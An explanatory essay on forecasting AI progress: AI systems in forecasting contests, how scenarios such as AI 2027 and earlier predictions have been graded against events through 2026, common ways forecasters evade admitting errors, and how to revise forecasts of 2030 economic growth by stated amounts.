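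In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and luck matters in a single contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of those startups, described AI's earlier cup successes as closer to "exhibition results" than to a strict head-to-head test.

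These live contests are more convincing than tests on past events, because a model may have learned the outcomes in training or may find them through a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites this problem as grounds for doubting several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters. On present evidence, the best AI systems are about as good as strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

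AI forecasts and market prices may also become less useful as separate sources. A startup founder told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. If those systems also start from market prices, agreement between their forecasts and the prices will add little evidence.

### Conditional and long-range questions

According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In 2026, experts at the institute still thought top superforecasters were better than AI at conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

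If AI becomes reliable at such questions, it could make conditional trees much cheaper. At $8 each, the 32 final forecasts in a tree of five questions would cost about $256. Few people would have the patience to make the 1,024 final forecasts in a tree of ten questions, but AI could make them for about $8,200.

More branches might also help to distinguish causes from mere signs, because an AI system could compare outcomes with and without a policy while keeping many other conditions the same. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the real world, so the institute is testing the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point after changing one decision.

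AI progress is particularly hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. This may be one large error that affects many related questions, or historical averages may be a poor starting point for forecasts about AI. According to the institute's experts, asking an AI system to pretend it expects rapid progress doesn't help, because the system raises every AI-related probability without working out the consequences.

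There is even less evidence about AI forecasters' long-range accuracy. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their forecasts over several years. It is still easy to ask for a long-range forecast. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes using a Metaculus tool to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

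Agreement between forecasters can make a forecast look better supported than it is. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. All three would do well under reciprocal scoring, but their agreement can't show whether 7% is accurate. For 2030, it makes sense to use AI forecasts first for indicators due within a few months, because their scores can soon show how much to trust them on the next set.

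## Grading forecasts as results arrive and revising them

Scoring rules need probabilities or ranges, but many of the best-known forecasts about AI are scenarios, essays or remarks in interviews. A grader can still assess them in four steps.

1. **Fix the rule before the results arrive.** It should state what counts as right, how close a near miss has to be, and how to combine the grades.
2. **Grade every prediction.** If one is too vague to settle, record that. If one was already true when the forecaster made it, give no credit.
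3. **Separate the kinds of error.** The forecaster may have started from a wrong figure, expected the right events at the wrong time, or expected events that don't happen at all.
4. **Revise the forecast for 2030 by a stated amount**, and keep the old version.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades all its predictions in the following year's edition. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. It is hard to tell whether 48% is good because the forecasts have no probabilities attached. The same rate would be excellent for events with a 20% chance but poor for events with an 80% chance.

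Outsiders can supply a missing grading rule if the deadline hasn't passed. In 2025 Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A reader of jessicata's collection *2025 in AI predictions* thought this meant only tasks that a prizewinner could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not prizewinning discoveries. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a more precise definition and gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Its author also wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions that people could have checked earlier.

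### What "65% of the predicted pace" measures

The most detailed grading of a fast forecast is the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote in which AI overtakes the best humans in 2027, with events up to the end of 2025. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that things moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

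This figure measures the pace of progress relative to the forecast, not the share of predictions that were correct. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

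The overall figure also depends on the weights. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. Their reason is sensible, but a grader should choose the weights before seeing the results.

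In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year, 33 months after. Dividing each interval by the pace and counting from publication gives the following dates.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
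| 48% | November 2028 | December 2030 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves their dates for a 65% pace to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

At any constant pace above 48%, the whole sequence would end before 2031. For someone forecasting the world at the end of 2030, the difference between 65% and 75% therefore matters less than whether AI research speeds up sharply once AI automates coding. Results from 2025 can't show whether it will. A commenter at Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and pointed out that the first doesn't imply the second.

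The 65% pace is relative to the scenario's timeline, not to the speed its authors expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but by publication his median for strong AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Using the middle of those years, and the end of 2027 for the scenario, their medians imply paces of roughly 85% and 44%. So progress in 2025 was slower than Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland expected.

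### Why the grade rose to 75%

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method, and used 75% as its working figure. Some of the increase may reflect faster progress, but the project had also changed the set of predictions. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the failed one on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025.

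Removing low grades raises an average even if nothing in the world has changed. If four categories have paces of 20%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the average is 65%. Without the lowest, it is 80%. February's results already had a mean of 75% under the other averaging method. To find out whether AI progress sped up between the two gradings, someone would have to apply the same rule to both sets of results.

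Old predictions are of little use for estimating how fast AI is moving now, so there is a case for leaving them out of that estimate. They still belong in the forecasters' track record. The AI Futures Project had published no newer grading by late November 2026.

### Which predictions failed, and how

The lowest grade in February was 17%, for how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the error was in the starting value. They lowered their estimate for early 2025 because an experiment by METR had found that AI tools slowed programmers down in that period. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year.

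Suppose a forecaster thinks AI saves researchers 10% of their time and expects this to double to 20% within a year. If the saving was actually 5% and rises to 10%, it has doubled as she predicted, but there appears to have been no progress because it now equals her original estimate. If it doubles again the next year, it will reach 20% one year later than she forecast. The defence is therefore reasonable, although nobody can observe the saving directly and both starting values are estimates.

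The prediction about company valuations was wrong mainly in its timing. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value only in October. Lifland later commented at Second Thoughts that valuations had since come close to the $1 trillion the scenario gave for April 2026.

Other predictions may have been wrong about the events themselves, not only their timing. The scenario gave the leading AI company a lead of three to nine months, but in February its authors estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario also predicted that in mid-2026 China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects and make computing power a high priority. The project's August update found no sign of this. It could still happen, but the authors would have to set a date after which they would count the prediction as wrong rather than late.

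*AI 2027*'s biggest quantitative miss was on how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The chosen survey showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to the forecasters, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* objected that such impressions come from people who already care about AI. One of the forecasters accepted that readers should trust the survey more than the forecasters' impressions, but suggested that they should perhaps have excluded the measure, since public awareness doesn't make AI progress faster or slower. The commenter agreed that it should have a separate grade. Grading it separately would be better than deleting it, because people who use *AI 2027* to think about politics need to know that this prediction failed.

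### When authors grade themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their calculations in a spreadsheet and answered critics, which is more than most forecasters do. Still, authors know what they meant, so they may read a vague sentence in the way that makes it true. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and the authors judged this correct. A reader told the AI Futures Project that he would have given the prediction a B or B-minus, because he had taken "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario doesn't describe that kind of learning until early 2027. The same reader had expected companies to keep their best models to themselves for at least four months, but thought the delay was now about one month. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

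Without a stated margin of error, almost any result can count as close. The scenario put China's best models about six months behind America's. Two versions of the August update call this "basically right", but one reports a gap of about four months and the other about seven.

Authors can also grade a corrected prediction instead of the original. METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph published with *AI 2027*. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the underlying model. The AI Futures Project rightly reports both ratios, since the first measures the accuracy of what readers saw and the second is a better guide to whether the model works.

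A good safeguard is to have someone who expects the opposite outcome grade the vague items separately, then publish both sets of grades. An AI model can help only if it isn't shown the project's answer first. A reader who asked one in March 2026 got 70%, but the model had started from the project's figure of 65%.

### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

Collier (2026) goes through the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with Kokotajlo, who wrote it, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo wrote the essay before ChatGPT existed, by asking what the obvious next step would be after each development.

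Many of the technical predictions came true. He expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer, in groups that check one another's results. He also expected AI assistants to become useful in 2026. Some predictions had the wrong date or size. He placed the US-China dispute over chips in 2024, but it began in 2022. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026 and now puts the number in the billions. He also expected new chip factories much too early, and he thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse.

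Other parts of the story never happened. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate systems for different political camps. He also thought AI agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. That error would have stayed hidden if he had predicted only that agents would arrive in 2025, and a forecaster who is right for the wrong reason may rely on the same reasoning next time.

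Kokotajlo says he "basically missed" on propaganda, but adds that its effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. A prediction that could be true without leaving any evidence can't be graded. People are more likely to revisit an old essay if it turned out well, so one essay's success doesn't show how often such scenarios succeed.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. Of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants gave to four results AI later achieved.

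| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three are benchmarks for language models. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities for all four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' judgement. But the same improvement in language models probably explains all four, so they are closer to one result, which would give odds of about 3 to 1.

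The participants overestimated progress on at least one technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters' median forecast for its cost in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but not enough to beat the trend rule. A forecaster who departs from a trend in either direction should therefore have a specific reason.

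Forecasters also gave a 14% chance to a result on a coding benchmark that AI then achieved. About one in seven events given that chance should happen, so this result suggests that forecasters are too cautious about AI mainly when combined with other errors in the same direction. By May, AI had also nearly met the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2026 forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. The panel's survey closed that month, so some panelists may have started from outdated figures rather than misjudged the pace.

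A single bad input can also ruin a careful forecast. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on an earlier forecast by Cotra. She was close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold improvement and a 243-fold one. She had relied mainly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, and had said she was less sure of the rate of algorithmic improvement than of any other input.

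Forecasters can also overstate how far progress is ahead of expectations. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions its author made in January for the end of the year, five given about an 80% chance and five about 20%. By 13 August, three of the likely ones had happened or probably had, including a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. One of the unlikely ones, a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, was ambiguous because AI had found publishable proofs, but critics doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper.

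The author concludes that AI is reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But the probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly. There were three or four, so progress was anywhere from on schedule to 30% ahead. Ten predictions are too few to distinguish between the two.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Most of the predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded were too fast.

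- Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.
- Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.
- An online commentator expected an improved version of the AI agent Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months.
- Another expected a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where the best model reached about 37%.

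jessicata notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect rapid progress, so the list can't show that forecasters in general are too optimistic about AI. Likewise, four surprising test results can't show that forecasters in general are too pessimistic.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades the forecasts that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. He expected American companies' secret algorithms to give them a lasting advantage. The scorecard marks this as wrong because Chinese models are only about three to six months behind. It leaves his prediction of AGI by 2027 open because the deadline hasn't passed. It does not count his forecast of AI revenue as a success because revenue is well below the path he described.

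On Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved from 2027 to 2028 between 2025 and 2026, even though AI kept passing benchmarks. A one-year delay after one year is what we would see if forecasters had not changed their view of the pace. Suppose they give the event a 30% chance in each coming year. The chance that it hasn't happened after two years is 0.7² = 49%, so the median is about two years away. If a year passes without the event and they still expect 30% a year, the median is again about two years away, so the forecast date moves one year later. The delay does suggest that forecasters didn't treat the benchmark results as a reason to expect the event sooner.

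### Common evasions

Forecasters on both sides can avoid admitting an error, often without meaning to.

| Evasion | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Redefining a term | Second Thoughts listed three outcomes that would support the "normal technology" view. A reader replied that all three could happen without AI being normal. | Both sides agree on the definition beforehand |
| Dropping a question | The August grading of *AI 2027* left out the failed SWE-bench prediction | Report the total with and without it |
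| Adding a condition | The AI Futures dates now assume that nobody slows AI down | Keep the old forecast and grade both |
| Dismissing the evidence | A commenter claimed that AI companies' revenue growth has no bearing on *AI 2027* | State in advance which results would count |
| "Only the timing was off" | Musk said in 2025 that superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure" | Name the last acceptable date |

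Some of these changes are legitimate. The AI Futures forecasters have a good reason for their condition, since it separates what is technically possible from what governments will allow. They should still say how the older forecasts turned out.

"Only the timing was off" can also be true, as it was for company valuations, but a long enough delay makes a forecast about 2030 wrong. If AI hasn't automated coding by about November 2028, events are moving at less than 48% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the scenario's ending after 2030. Anyone who uses the scenario to forecast 2030 could decide now to abandon it if that date passes without automated coding. Sceptics need a similar deadline. For example, they could state how much use of AI in hospitals by 2028 would contradict their view that adoption will be slow.

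### What early capability results say about the economy

Forecasting AI's abilities correctly is limited evidence that someone can forecast its economic effects. In a 2021 essay, Kokotajlo expected AI assistants in 2026 but no economic growth from AI that year. In a prediction that jessicata collected, Matthew Barnett expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about 2029, but doesn't expect American growth above 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029. If he is right, several years of accurate capability forecasts would be little evidence about growth.

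Forecasters can err in opposite directions on capability and revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a 2025 survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project reports that the actual score was 81% and that the respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

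Revenue is a better early sign of economic effects than a benchmark score because customers have to find AI worth paying for. In 2026 Second Thoughts put the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion, and called this extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for systems as capable as benchmark scores imply. That is about 0.2% of America's roughly $30 trillion GDP. If revenue doubled every year for four years, it would reach about $1 trillion, or 3% of today's GDP, and if it tripled every year, about $4.9 trillion, or 16%. The effect on GDP would differ from these figures, since some customers are abroad and some of the spending replaces other spending. But revenue growth over the next two years should help to show which economic forecasts are still plausible.

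The 2022 tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030, when its next questions resolve. These include labour force participation in OECD countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services. Researchers can then check whether the people who were most accurate about AI were also more accurate about the economy. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found no significant link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, although those beliefs concern catastrophes rather than economic growth.

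### Revising by a stated amount

The AI Futures Project reports how much its forecasters revise their estimates and why. In April 2026, it reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo had also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He listed this last change separately, which helps readers because it is a judgement rather than a measurement. During 2025, both forecasters had revised in the other direction, toward later dates.

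Kokotajlo also let the grading of *AI 2027* change his forecast only slightly. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace implies an automated coder in mid-2027, but in August he moved his date only one month earlier. His simplified model gives May 2028, so a one-month shift amounts to giving the grading a weight of about a tenth. A small weight makes sense because the grading and the model share evidence, such as METR's time horizons.

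The same problem affects the agreement among the project's three forecasting methods, which are based on time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of coding. Kokotajlo treats this agreement as a reason for more confidence. But the AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple speed-up model before choosing his inputs. Lifland also moves his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He did the same with an earlier model, forecasting a superhuman coder in 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

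Regular revisions have not brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts closer together. A reader of the August update noticed this and asked which milestones would resolve the disagreement. None of the replies included one, and one of the two forecasters said the persistent gap was causing him "angst".

A forecaster of economic growth in 2030 should decide in advance which part of her forecast each result will change. Suppose she gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expects growth of 5% with it and 2.2% without it, so her expected growth is 2.8%. She decides that if AI research clearly speeds up by the end of 2027, she will double her odds on rapid progress from 0.25 to 0.5, which raises the chance to 33%. AI use in health care will change only the growth she expects with rapid progress. She will raise that figure from 5% to 6% if AI use in health care keeps pace with its use in finance,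 and lower it to 4% if it falls behind.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Chance of rapid progress | Growth with it | Expected growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's forecast | 20% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Research speeds up, no clear result on health care | 33% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Research speeds up, health care keeps pace | 33% | 6% | 3.5% |
| Research speeds up, health care falls behind | 33% | 4% | 2.8% |

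In the last row, her forecast is back at its starting value, although AI has improved faster than she expected. If she had revised it based on capability alone, she would have raised it to 3.1%.
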